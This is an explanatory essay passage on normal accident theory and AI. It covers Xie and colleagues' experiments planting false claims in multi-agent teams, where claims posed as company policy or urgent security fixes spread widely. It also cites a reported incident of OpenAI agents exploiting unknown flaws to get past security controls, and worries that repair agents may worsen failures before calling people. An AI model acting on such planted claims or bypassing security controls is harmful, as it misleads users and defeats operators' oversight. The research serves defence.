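Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false statement in small teams of agents and tracked how many agents came to rely on it. They used six common frameworks, two for each of three layouts. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, workers report to a manager. In a mesh, every agent reads everything.

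Their first experiment used a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the standing instructions of the agent that began the work, and counted other agents as affected if they repeated the notice or relied on it, but not if they rejected it. By the end, every agent was affected in five of the six frameworks, and an average of 89 percent were affected in the sixth. The teams included agents assigned to review the work, but these reviewers did not reliably stop the error.

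In the star layout, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. An error planted with the manager reached the whole team in both frameworks, while one planted with a worker reached only 10 percent of agents in one framework and 16 percent in the other. The manager was a common-mode connection, but it also filtered out most of the errors that came from workers.

These figures overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because agents are built to follow their standing instructions. In a later experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as a plain message instead. The claim seldom reached the final product in most settings, but it did in 47 percent of one framework's runs on mathematics problems. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it got through in 77 to 100 percent of runs in five frameworks and 32 to 52 percent in the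 sixth, CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both have a star layout, yet such claims almost always got through in LangGraph, so layout alone does not determine how far an error spreads. How readily agents believe a message and how the framework passes it on also matter.

Xie and colleagues also built a mathematical model with a threshold much like the toy model's. An error grows at first if *βρ* > *δ*, where *β* is the chance that a message carrying the error persuades its reader and *δ* is the rate at which agents drop the error. The network's spectral radius, *ρ*, measures how strongly the connections can multiply an error as messages go round. The spectral radius is 3 when four agents all read each other, about 1.7 for a manager with three workers, and 0 for a one-way chain.

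The threshold is a poor guide to short chains. By this test, an error should never spread widely in a chain, because each agent has only one reader and the error cannot multiply. But an error can reach the end of a chain without multiplying. When Xie and colleagues passed a meaningless codeword down a chain of five agents, it reached 92 percent of them. In short chains, the main question is whether anyone along the way checks the message. The threshold is more useful for large systems with branches and loops.

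The experiments were also small, with only three to five agents per team, and the researchers planted the errors instead of waiting for agents to make their own. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a rough aid to early analysis, not a calibrated measure of risk. But the agents' trust in each other was probably not specific to this setup, since Shekkizhar and colleagues saw the same trust in newer models without planting any errors.

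### Ways to loosen a system, and what they cost

Loose designs are often less efficient, as Leveson and colleagues point out, so engineers do not loosen everything. Perrow's example was Canada's nuclear reactors, which were reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. Some loosening sacrifices less efficiency. For example, Perrow saw no engineering reason to store spent fuel on top of a nuclear plant, where a power failure could set off a second disaster.

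Four methods suit AI deployments in particular.

| Method | How it loosens the system | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation step | Someone approves an action before it takes effect | Delay, and approval by habit |
| Staged release | A new version goes to a few sites first | Everyone else waits, even for safety fixes |
| Rate limit | A cap on actions keeps a fault small until someone notices | Less capacity in a real emergency |
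| Manual fallback | Staff can do the work without the AI system | Spare staff and regular practice |

Bianchi and colleagues suggested that self-driving cars that include a language model should have a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation, since the model might be connected to the brakes, steering and accelerator. This would work well for a change of destination. It would be useless for emergency braking, because a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 56 metres in the two seconds it might take to read the question. A confirmation step uses up slack, so where there is none to spare, it is safer to leave the language model disconnected from the brakes.

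Xie and colleagues measured how much checking slows down a team of agents. They added a program that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already verified, and sends false ones back for correction. When agents only reviewed their own work, 32 percent of runs produced a usable result without the error the researchers had planted, and those runs averaged 92 seconds. With the fastest version of the checking program, the success rate rose to 88 percent and the average time to 150 seconds. The strictest version reached 93 percent but took 218 seconds and processed four and a half times as much text as self-review.

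Blocking false messages mattered more than detecting them. When Xie and colleagues let the program detect false claims but not block them, only 3 percent of runs avoided the error, compared with 2 percent with no protection. Blocking was also not enough without a way to correct the message and continue the work. An existing tool that replaced whole suspect messages kept the error out of the final product in 79 percent of runs, but only 11 percent ended with a usable result.

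Slowing an error's spread can limit the damage even when nothing stops it completely. In one star-shaped team, the quickest version of the program cut the chance that a message would pass on the error from 42 percent to 7 percent. By the study's formula, the error could still grow, but it had reached only 18 percent of agents when the work ended, compared with 80 percent without the program. A rate limit similarly gives people time to notice a fault while it is still small, provided the limit is low enough and somebody is watching.

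A manual fallback is the hardest of the four to maintain, because staff lose practice and neglect small preparations, such as labelling drug cabinet drawers. Staff also need to know who may switch the AI system off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that shared responsibility can support effective checks when roles and powers to intervene are clear, but becomes a weakness when there are gaps between them. A hospital or grid operator can test its fallback by switching the AI system off on an ordinary working day and timing how long staff take to resume the work.

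## The argument that some accidents are inevitable, premise by premise

Perrow's argument that some systems are bound to have accidents has five premises, although he did not number them himself.

1. Every part of a system can fail.
2. In an interactively complex system, some failures will combine in ways that nobody could foresee.
3. In a tightly coupled system, people do not have time to work out what is happening before the failure spreads.
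4. Extra safeguards make the system more complex, so they cannot solve the problem.
5. Tight coupling requires central control, complexity requires local judgement, and no organization can fully have both.

If all five premises are true, a system that is complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a system accident, however well people run it. Premises 1 to 3 describe how the accident happens. Premises 4 and 5 rule out the two obvious remedies, installing more safety equipment and organizing people better.

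### Failures that nobody foresaw

Perrow counted almost everything as a part that can fail, including design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings. Few people would disagree that these can fail, and software alone has many faults. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, so a program of 100,000 lines would have at least 1,500.

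Leveson and colleagues object that an accident can happen without any part failing. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced a false signal, which was normal for that equipment. The software took the signal to mean that the craft had landed, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The lander crashed even though its legs, engines and software had all worked as specified.

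This objection strengthens Perrow's conclusion in one way, because even perfect parts would not have prevented the crash. But it also makes the crash look more preventable, since engineers could have found the conflict by comparing two specifications.

The premise about unforeseeable combinations is harder to defend. Engineers had described most of the Three Mile Island sequence before it happened. Perrow can still make the weaker claim that nobody can check every combination in a complex system. That is true, but it does not follow that the unchecked combinations are likely or dangerous.

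An example from control engineering shows where the premise is right. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes "bursting", a fault that engineers encountered in the 1970s and 1980s in controllers that adjust themselves to the machine they control. Such a controller could run smoothly for a long time, suddenly begin to swing back and forth, and then settle down again. During the quiet period, its inputs carried too little information to keep its estimates accurate, so the estimates drifted. The swings supplied the missing information, which corrected the estimates. Designers could not predict bursting because it happened only when the controller was running a real machine.

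Engineers could reduce bursting once they understood it, although the more complex controllers they turned to had their own problems. So a combination of failures is unforeseeable only until someone has seen it and told others. Before Three Mile Island, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers.

### How much time operators have

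Whether Perrow's premise about time holds depends on how engineers choose to build a system. Leveson and colleagues point out that a nuclear plant does not have to be tightly coupled, even if the nuclear reaction itself is by nature. They suspect that Perrow generalized from the United States, where the nuclear industry historically used one basic design for political reasons.

Perrow partly agreed. In *Accidents, Normal*, he wrote that American power companies took their reactor design from the navy, whose reactors were smaller and safer, and enlarged it to an unsafe size to save money. On this account, if the accident became inevitable, it was because people chose to build that kind of plant, not because of nuclear power itself.

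It is also unclear how much time operators need. According to Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, the first twenty minutes of the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse were almost identical to those at Three Mile Island. Then an operator named Derivan realized what was happening. The leak at Three Mile Island lasted about 140 minutes, so the crew there had several times as long to work this out.

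The comparison is not quite fair, because Davis-Besse was running at low power and its crew had more time to respond. Still, it shows that the premise is a claim about probability. The less time a crew has, the less likely anyone is to understand an unfamiliar accident, but there is no cutoff below which understanding it becomes impossible.

### Why extra safeguards can backfire

Engineers often rely on redundancy, keeping a spare part or person ready in case the first one fails. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards might make the plants less secure, for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, in which the addition itself defeats the other protections, as when a new guard secretly works for the attackers. The second is social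 shirking, in which each guard may leave the watching to the others. The third is overcompensation, in which managers who feel safer take bigger risks.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, added other ways extra guards could do harm, such as weakening each guard's sense of belonging to a valued team. He cited interviews suggesting that some plants had seen such effects. But he noted, as Sagan had acknowledged, that these arguments show only that managers should think carefully about the number of guards, not that extra guards bring no benefit.

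Redundancy stops helping when the remaining risk comes from failures with a shared cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety pump fails on one in every 100 occasions when a plant needs it. If pumps fail independently, each extra pump makes a total failure 100 times less likely. But if one in 20 of those failures has a shared cause that disables every pump at once, such as a power cut, then all the pumps will fail together on at least one in every 2,000 occasions, however many the plant installs.

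| Number of pumps | Total failure if pumps fail independently | Total failure if 1 in 20 failures has a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

When pumps can fail from shared causes, a second pump is well worth having, but a third prevents only about one failure in every 11,000 uses. If the third pump and its controls cause a dangerous interaction more often than that, the plant would be safer without them.

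The booster joints on the space shuttle *Challenger* had a backup that did not work independently. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. Leveson and colleagues add that confidence in the second seal helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather. They agree with Perrow that redundancy does not protect against design errors and can make them more dangerous. Redundancy works best in loosely coupled systems, against random failures of parts.

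They reply to Perrow that redundancy is only one route to safety, and among the most expensive and least effective. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, or use connectors that fit only the right socket. A plant that holds no toxic gas cannot release any, whatever combination of failures occurs.

Premise 4 is therefore false of safeguards in general, but it is a fair warning about alarms, monitors and backups, which add parts that can themselves fail. Perrow also favoured redesign, so he and Leveson disagree less about what engineers could do than about whether companies will accept the cost.

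### Central control and local judgement

Perrow's premise about organization is that tight coupling and interactive complexity require conflicting kinds of control. In a tightly coupled system, events move quickly and in a fixed order, so there is no time for discussion. Only people at the top can see the whole system, so they need to decide the response. But when small failures combine in unexpected ways, only the operators nearest the equipment can make sense of them, and they need the freedom to depart from the plan. Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organization to provide both kinds of control. He found that risky systems tended to have too much central control because managers and designers prefer to keep power.

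Researchers on high-reliability organizations reply that shared goals and training can combine central direction with local freedom. More specifically, Leveson and colleagues propose that experts who understand the whole system work out emergency procedures in advance, and that operators practise them until they can act at once. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. But that sailor cannot order a landing to go ahead, and aborting one is almost always safe because there is little other traffic around a carrier.

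Pilots at a busy airport may also abandon a landing and climb away, but doing so is riskier there. Some have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. No pilot could have solved that problem from the cockpit, so someone had to change the procedures or the runways.

Local authority therefore works well when operators have a safe state to retreat to. The crew at Three Mile Island had no clearly safe option, since cutting the emergency water flow and leaving it on both carried risks. The dilemma is real in systems where every available action is risky, but designers can remove it from many others.

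### Hopkins's objections

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins criticized the theory as a whole in *The limits of normal accident theory*. He argued that it covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are so ill-defined that it is unclear which accidents belong even in that category, that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects, and that it offers little guidance for policy. He also thought that later versions, which added interest groups and power, had replaced the theory instead of extending it.

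The objection that the theory covers few accidents is especially serious for anyone who wants to use it to predict catastrophes. Perrow did not count Bhopal or Chernobyl as system accidents, so even a perfect test for system accidents could have missed both. The objection that the theory's terms are badly defined is also fair, as the dispute over air traffic control shows.

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) challenged Perrow's main example. He argued that management failures, particularly failures to pass on information, readily explain the accident. He also suggested that Perrow's theory came from a wish to stop people blaming operators, and noted that blaming management does this equally well. Babcock & Wilcox had kept nine earlier valve failures from its customers, which is strong evidence for his reading.

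Perrow's best reply is that investigators judge in hindsight. Those who find two bad conditions after an accident tend to blame them, but nobody examines the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. He gave the example of a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia, which government safety inspectors declared very safe shortly before a toxic leak. After the leak, they came back and called it "an accident waiting to happen".

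This reply is a good reason to be cautious about Hopkins's explanation, but it applies equally to Perrow's, since investigators who look for complexity can also find it anywhere. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to rate both management and structure at many plants before any of them had an accident. Both explanations could also be right about Three Mile Island, where poor communication could have left the crew unprepared and the plant's structure could have kept an unprepared crew from recovering.

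### Inevitable eventually and likely soon

None of the five premises includes an accident rate. If a system has the same small chance of an accident every year, and accidents are *T* years apart on average, the chance of at least one within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

| Average time between accidents | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 33% | Almost 100% |
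| 1,000 years | 2% | 63% |
| 10,000 years | 0.2% | 10% |

All three systems will have an accident if they run for long enough, but a plant with the rate in the bottom row will probably close long before its first one. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* quotes a remark by Shrivastava and colleagues that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes".

Even over unlimited time, an accident is inevitable only if the risk does not fall fast enough, and the risk may fall if a system becomes more linear. If a system starts with a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident each year and improvements halve that chance every decade, the total chance over all future time is only about 1.4 percent.

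The claim that an accident will happen one day is hard to refute because it gives no rate, so almost any record fits it. If one plant runs for 20 years without a system accident, we can be 95 percent confident only that such accidents happen there less than about once in seven years. A thousand accident-free years, combined across many similar plants, would lower that limit to about once in 330 years, which is still consistent with an accident happening one day.

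Leveson and colleagues describe how this has stalled the debate. A plane crash seems to support Perrow, and the long decline in crashes his opponents. Sagan's collection of near misses with American nuclear weapons could show either that the country was lucky or that its defences were strong. Perrow's 1981 forecast for the nuclear industry was more useful because it gave a number that others could check.

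### Why catastrophes are rarer than accidents

Perrow limited his argument by pointing out that a catastrophe requires several coincidences beyond the accident itself. Broughton's *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* reports that more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate leaked at Bhopal and at least 3,800 people died immediately. Many of the victims lived close to the plant in flimsy houses, had no warning and did not know the gas was toxic. The leak in West Virginia involved a smaller amount of a less toxic gas, and few people were outdoors. About 100 people needed hospital treatment.

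Perrow gave other examples of luck and warning. A cloud of explosive vapour once drifted over a Florida suburb at night, when no cars were around to ignite it. The people below the Vaiont dam had no warning, but a few hours' notice saved nearly everyone when the Teton Dam failed in the United States.

Larger counts support Perrow. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2018), an American campaign group, cites government data showing that regulated chemical facilities had about 150 accidents a year that officials classed as "catastrophic". Yet all the accidents in the data killed 58 people in total. The government also judged most of them preventable, which in Perrow's terms suggests component failures.

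None of the 17 American releases that had Bhopal's potential became a Bhopal, but 17 is a small number. If each had a one-in-ten chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still be about a one-in-six chance that none would. The record doesn't rule out even a one-in-seven chance per release.

People at the time drew opposite lessons from the same good safety record. In February 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *Concern for Safety* reported that no American chemical accident had killed a large number of people in nearly four decades. But a safety survey five months earlier had warned of a "real potential" for a Bhopal-style leak at one of Union Carbide's American plants.

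AI could make these coincidences less independent. The 17 releases happened at different times, so companies could learn from one before the next. If many plants used the same AI model and it failed on the same input, they could all have releases at once. The wind would probably be blowing in the wrong direction at some of them, and nobody would have had a chance to learn from the first release.

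### How researchers applied the argument to AI

Maas, a legal scholar, argued in 2018 that AI systems might be even more prone to system accidents than nuclear plants, because AI systems are opaque, they often act faster than people can intervene, and many are part of large networks. He also extended the premise about safeguards to AI, arguing that self-monitoring software and automatic shutdowns can fail without anyone noticing and encourage people to trust the system too much. In the 2003 Iraq war, for example, crews of Patriot air defence systems habitually approved incorrect requests to fire, and the missiles hit friendly aircraft.

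Maas added that people learn from near misses, but may not know what one looks like in an opaque AI system. Perrow's operators had this problem to a lesser degree.

Maas also described exceptions, which weaken his broad claim that AI systems meet all of Perrow's criteria. Courts that use algorithms to help decide sentences act slowly enough for someone to spot a mistake. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety and in sharing lessons. He was most worried about competitive settings such as war and high-frequency trading, where slowing down means losing. His exceptions suggest that the setting matters more than the use of AI itself.

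Alan Chan made a related argument in his 2021 paper *Loss of Control*. The Reason magazine article *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA* summarizes his view that AI tends to make whatever it is used in more complex and more tightly coupled. Designers have to choose which features of the world an AI system takes into account, and Chan warned that they may learn only "after an accident informs them to that effect" that a feature matters. His warning is a good AI version of the premise about unforeseeable failures.

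The Reason article also shows how easily people stretch Perrow's terms. It describes the home-buying business of Zillow, an American property website, as tightly coupled AI. Zillow used an algorithm to predict which homes would rise in value and bought 27,000 of them. It had sold only 17,000 when it closed the division and wrote off $304 million. In Perrow's terms, this looks like a component failure in a system with plenty of time to stop, because one forecast was wrong and the losses built up over months.

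*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving AI a larger role makes a system harder for its operators to understand, and so leads to more system accidents. It warns that software that explains failures can add to the confusion, as two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island did by giving conflicting readings. An AI system that reports only that something is wrong may be easier to fix than one that gives a false reason. The paper also found some malicious intent in only eight of 92 incidents from a public database of AI failures. This suggests that most AI incidents are accidents, but it doesn't show how many are system accidents.

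In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues judged AI complex but still loosely coupled. They expected it to move closer to nuclear plants on Perrow's chart as people connected models to each other and to other software. They also proposed two new properties, availability and incompleteness. AI is available because anyone with basic programming skills can build on a model, whereas few can build a reactor. It is incomplete because companies release models that work only up to a certain level of accuracy. Availability has more to do with the number of deployments than with their structure, so even this structural account of AI risk includes a factor related to how many deployments there are.

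Their forecast was right about the direction of change. A newsletter item on their paper, *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, noted that the loose coupling began to change when OpenAI let its models use plug-ins, which connect a chatbot to outside services. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) described assistants that plan and carry out a series of actions for a user, and warned of knock-on effects when many of them interact, as AI agents now routinely do.

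The cloud infrastructure that AI services run on is also a concern. In slides from a December 2025 talk, Woods (2025), a safety researcher, used that October's outage at Amazon's cloud service to show how one breakdown can take down critical services for many apparently unrelated users. More large outages followed within about a month, including at Microsoft's Azure and at Cloudflare. These outages spread, unlike the computer failures of 2000, which stayed isolated. They are not evidence about AI itself, but a cloud provider's failures also affect the AI services that share it.

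It would still be wrong to put all AI in the same quarter of the chart as nuclear plants. Many deployments have become more tightly coupled and interactively complex, but a chatbot whose user reads every answer before acting on it has hardly changed in either respect.

### Could an AI controller escape the dilemma?

Perrow's dilemma about central and local control depends on human limits, because managers are too far away to see the details and operators can't see the whole system from where they work. An AI controller could in principle read every sensor in a plant, compare all the readings and act within a second, which would combine central and local control.

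Boris Tane, a software developer who has started a company based on the idea, argues for something similar in online services. When a service fails, AI agents would investigate first and fix what they could. They would call a person only for a new kind of problem, and would have the evidence ready.

In the August blog post *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) accepts that using AI agents to handle incidents will often work. A controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, and AI agents are complex enough to attempt this. But he worries that the agents may not recognize when a failure is beyond their ability to fix, and that their attempted repairs may make it worse before anyone calls a person. The people called in then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since. They might also have to counteract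 agents that are still attempting repairs.

Hochstein predicts this but gives no example of it happening. As evidence that agents can behave unexpectedly, he cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents pursued their goals by using previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls. This led to breaches at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent with permission to repair a live system could also pursue its goal by unexpected means, though that is different from botching a repair.

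Speed also does not solve the information problem. As Chan pointed out, an AI system, like a person, depends on its instruments and on what people chose to measure. A fast controller at Three Mile Island that relied on the pressurizer level would have cut the water flow sooner. One that compared the level with the heat in the drain pipe and the falling pressure might have found the leak within minutes. An AI controller can ease the dilemma when its instruments provide the information needed to identify the failure and the failure resembles ones it has encountered before, but in a true system accident neither condition may hold.

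The rule for sailors on aircraft carriers suggests a safer way to use such agents. Operators could let an agent act on its own only to return the system to a known safe state, such as by restoring the last working version of a program, and require it to call a person after its first failed repair. This works better for a website, which can usually go back to yesterday's version, than for a power grid, where switching off part of the system may cut power to a hospital.

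### Abandon, restrict or redesign

Perrow concluded that society should abandon some of the systems that could cause a catastrophe, sharply scale back others to limit the damage they could do, and redesign others to be more linear and more loosely coupled. All three policies depend on how much harm a system could do. He also suggested moving dangerous plants away from cities and making companies pay the full cost of their accidents, since they take more risks when the public pays. He thought operators might reasonably bear some risk, users and bystanders less, and future generations the least.

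Bianchi and colleagues reduce these policies to two, abandoning and redesigning, and conclude that "abandoning AI is not an option". They leave out restriction, which may be the most useful of the three for AI. They also treat AI as a single technology that society must accept or reject as a whole. Perrow's policies are easier to apply to one deployment at a time, because a company can abandon one use of AI and keep the others.

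Maas suggested limiting an AI system's speed or autonomy outside the setting its designers intended, using different kinds of AI in connected systems so that they do not all fail together, and sharing incident reports. He was sceptical of relying on a person to approve each decision, because that person may simply take the blame when something goes wrong.

Hopkins's complaint that the theory has little relevance to policy is partly justified, because a manager cannot choose among the three policies from complexity and coupling alone. The choice also depends on the hazard, the benefit and the alternatives. A grid operator might refuse to let an AI agent control the equipment that disconnects damaged lines, since an error there could spread within seconds. The operator might let an agent reroute power in one district only, and might redesign the grid's demand forecasts so that engineers see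 them an hour before anything acts on them.

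## Whether complexity and coupling have predicted accidents where they were measured

Perrow admitted that his chart might not be a set of predictions about which systems will have accidents, although it looks like one. His footnote about air traffic control, which Leveson and colleagues quote, applies to the whole chart. In it, he wrote that he might have placed systems partly from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents, instead of examining their properties separately. He saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity", because his scheme had grown out of the systems it classified.

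A chart drawn this way would match the accident record even if complexity and coupling had no effect on accidents. To address this, Perrow proposed that researchers examine systems he had not covered, collect data using stricter concepts, and try different positions for the systems already on the chart, but few have done so.

### What a fair test requires

Raters should work from each system's design and operating rules without seeing its accident record, because the ratings must not depend on the outcomes. If two people rate each system separately, the gap between their scores also shows how much Hopkins's complaint about vague definitions matters in practice.

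Ratings also need a date, because coupling changes over time. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes what the researcher Scott Snook called "practical drift", in which staff gradually depart from written procedures to work more efficiently. A system that began tightly coupled becomes looser, and this becomes dangerous when an emergency requires everyone to act in step again. A rating based on the written procedures would miss that loosening.

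The systems being compared should have similar hazards, and the test has to account for exposure, meaning how much each system operates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over five years 10 complex plants have 12 toxic releases and 40 simple plants have 16. The simple plants have more releases in total, but the complex ones have three times as many per plant each year (0.24 against 0.08). If each complex plant also handles three times as much material, the rate per ton is the same in both groups, so complexity appears dangerous only if the researcher uses the rate per plant.

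Outcomes also need to be counted consistently. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow noted that petrochemical companies were giving their riskiest maintenance work to contractors, whose deaths did not appear in the industry's safety statistics. A comparison based on those statistics would make a plant look safer simply because it had hired contractors.

### Airliners, nuclear weapons and mines

Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow's chart does not predict accidents, because the systems in its complex and tightly coupled quarter do not have the highest accident rates. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons in that quarter, but airliners rarely crash, and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. Many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates, although he put most manufacturing in the opposite quarter. Mining has always been dangerous, and it is also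 fairly low on the chart.

Some of these counterexamples are weaker than they look. Perrow's chart has a separate entry for chemical plants, which he considered complex and tightly coupled, so their accidents support his theory. He attributed most mining accidents to component failures, which his theory is not meant to predict. But component failures can kill just as many people, so mining is still a reason for caution about using the chart to predict deaths.

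The record of nuclear weapons looks worse if near misses count as outcomes. Sagan collected these near misses in the American arsenal, particularly during the Cuban missile crisis, which he had chosen as a hard test for Perrow's theory. He ended up supporting the theory, contrary to his initial beliefs.

Airliners are the best counterexample, because there are enough flights to establish that their accident rate is low. But Leveson and colleagues don't give comparable rates for their examples, and crashes per million flights are hard to compare with deaths per thousand miners. Their examples show that the chart is unreliable across industries, but complexity and coupling may still affect accident rates within an industry.

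Leveson and colleagues call Perrow's reasoning about complexity "obvious and correct", but blame two mistakes for his chart's failures. One was comparing systems with different hazards. Perrow treated the transformation of raw materials as a mark of high-risk systems, and said bakeries were safe because their interactions were linear. Leveson and colleagues reply that a bakery with complex interactions would still be very unlikely to explode, because it does not contain much energy or poison that could be released.

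The other mistake was to rate whole industries instead of particular designs. Perrow rated all space missions as complex and tightly coupled, although spacecraft engineers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs. A single rating for "AI in healthcare" would repeat this mistake by covering both a program that drafts letters and one that controls a drug pump.

### Wolf's refinery studies

Refineries are a better place to test the theory because there are many of them, with similar hazards but different designs. Frederick Wolf, an American management researcher, used them for a series of studies. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), he noted that the theory had been very rarely tested since Perrow's book appeared in 1984.

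His first study, a doctoral dissertation from 2000, covered 36 refineries between 1992 and 1997. John Sammarco, an engineer at a US government mining-safety laboratory, described its method in his own dissertation, *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems* (2003). Wolf divided each refinery into unit processes, the pipes that link them, and nodes, which are the points where pipes and processes connect and where operators monitor and control the flow, pressure and temperature. He then estimated how many states each of these parameters could be in and multiplied all the numbers together:

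*C* = *Q*₁ × *Q*₂ × … × *Q*ₙ

Here *Q* is the number of possible states of one parameter, *N* is the number of parameters in the whole refinery, and *C* is the largest number of states the refinery could be in. An imaginary refinery with ten processes, four nodes in each process and three parameters at each node has 120 parameters. If every parameter can be low, normal or high, *C* is 3¹²⁰, or about 10⁵⁷. One extra node would make it 27 times larger. Wolf used the index only to rank refineries, so its absolute size does not matter.

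A more serious problem is that the index, like a count of possible pairs, ignores which parts can affect each other. A refinery with ten isolated lines would score the same as one with ten lines that shared a cooling system, if both had 120 parameters. The index also rises with size, and larger refineries have more valves and seals that can leak, so they would probably have more releases even if interactions did not matter. Sammarco mentions no correction for size.

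Wolf rated coupling by the type of manufacturing process. He classed continuous processes as more tightly coupled than batch and semi-continuous ones, because the steps in a continuous process have a fixed order and little slack. Refineries use all three types, so giving a whole plant one label repeats, on a smaller scale, the mistake of giving a whole industry one rating. Sammarco also criticized this measure as too coarse.

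Refineries that were complex and tightly coupled by these measures had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions. Sammarco considered this the strongest scientific support the theory had received. The refinery comparison also avoids most of the circularity in Perrow's chart, because knowledge of a refinery's accidents is less likely to influence an index calculated from its equipment.

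### Scarce resources and tight coupling

Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and asked whether coupling might depend partly on money. He compared each refinery's available resources with its number of reportable releases, which are accidental releases large enough that the law requires companies to report them to the government. The two were related (*p* = .01). If resources and releases were unconnected, a relationship at least that strong would appear by chance in about one in a hundred such studies.

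Wolf concluded that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. This fits Perrow's list of the marks of loose coupling, which includes slack. If Wolf is right, two refineries with identical equipment could be coupled differently because only one has spare staff.

But a shortage of money can cause releases without affecting coupling. A refinery that postpones maintenance will have more worn seals, and each leak may be an ordinary component failure. The cause could also run the other way, since repeated accidents cost a refinery money in repairs and shutdowns. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to check whether poorer refineries had more failures to begin with or were worse at stopping failures from spreading, because only the second would be evidence about coupling.

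### Testing the combination

Perrow's theory predicts that complexity and coupling are especially dangerous in combination, not just that each is bad. Statisticians call this kind of combined effect an interaction between two variables. The invented numbers below show what a researcher would look for.

| Releases per 100 refinery-years | Looser coupling | Tighter coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower complexity** | 10 | 20 |
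| **Higher complexity** | 20 | ? |

Suppose there are 10 releases when neither complexity nor coupling is present. If each property adds 10, there should be 30 releases when both are present, and if each doubles the number, there should be 40. A count of 60 would mean that the two properties together do more harm than either adding or multiplying their separate effects predicts. A count of 40 would be evidence of an interaction only if the researcher expected the effects to add.

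Wolf and Sampson (2007) reported an interaction between complexity and coupling in *Evidence of an Interaction Involving Complexity and Coupling as Predicted by Normal Accident Theory*. This is closer to Perrow's claim than a separate link between releases and each property. But refinery size could produce a similar pattern. If tightly coupled refineries have twice as many leaks per valve, and refineries rated as complex have twice as many valves, refineries with both properties will have four times as many leaks as those with neither. That is more than the two separate increases added together, even if no failures combine in unexpected ways.

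Wolf's studies also cover only one industry, and the periods of the two samples described here overlap almost completely, so they provide less independent confirmation than studies of different industries, such as refineries, hospitals and railways, would.

### From releases to catastrophes

Most of the events these studies counted were far from catastrophic. A reportable release can result from a single failed seal, which makes it a component failure accident. A higher number of reportable releases at complex refineries would therefore not show that those refineries have more system accidents, unless investigators also worked out how each release happened.

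Seventy refineries over five years give 350 refinery-years. If a refinery has a catastrophe once in 10,000 years on average, a sample of that size has about a 3 percent chance of including one. Observing ten would take more than 1,400 years with the same 70 refineries.

Studies like Wolf's therefore provide only indirect evidence about catastrophes, by treating smaller releases as early signs. This works if the refineries that leak most often are also the most likely to have a very large leak, which is plausible but not certain. A refinery might have many small leaks because its equipment is old, while a newer one might leak rarely but store ten times as much toxic gas.

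### Sammarco's measures for computer systems

Sammarco wanted to rate a system's complexity before it was built, so in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005) he worked from the written requirements for how the system must respond to each input. Computers had begun to run mining machinery by then, and regulators had recorded 11 computer-related mining incidents in the United States between 1995 and 2001, and 71 in Australia.

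Software turned the requirements into a graph, with a point for each variable and an arrow between two variables if one depends on the other. Sammarco proposed 15 measures of such graphs to represent three of Perrow's attributes: interconnected subsystems, common-mode connections, and multiple controls. For example, the number of arrows leaving a point represented common-mode connections, and the number arriving represented multiple controls.

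To measure how interconnected a graph was, he counted the independent paths through it, a standard software measure called cyclomatic complexity. The formula is *V* = *e* − *n* + 2, where *e* is the number of arrows and *n* the number of points. Four points in a row have three arrows, so *V* is 1. With seven arrows, the same four points have a *V* of 5. An assembly line with 100 stations would score only 1, so this measure avoids the main fault of Wolf's index by counting connections instead of parts.

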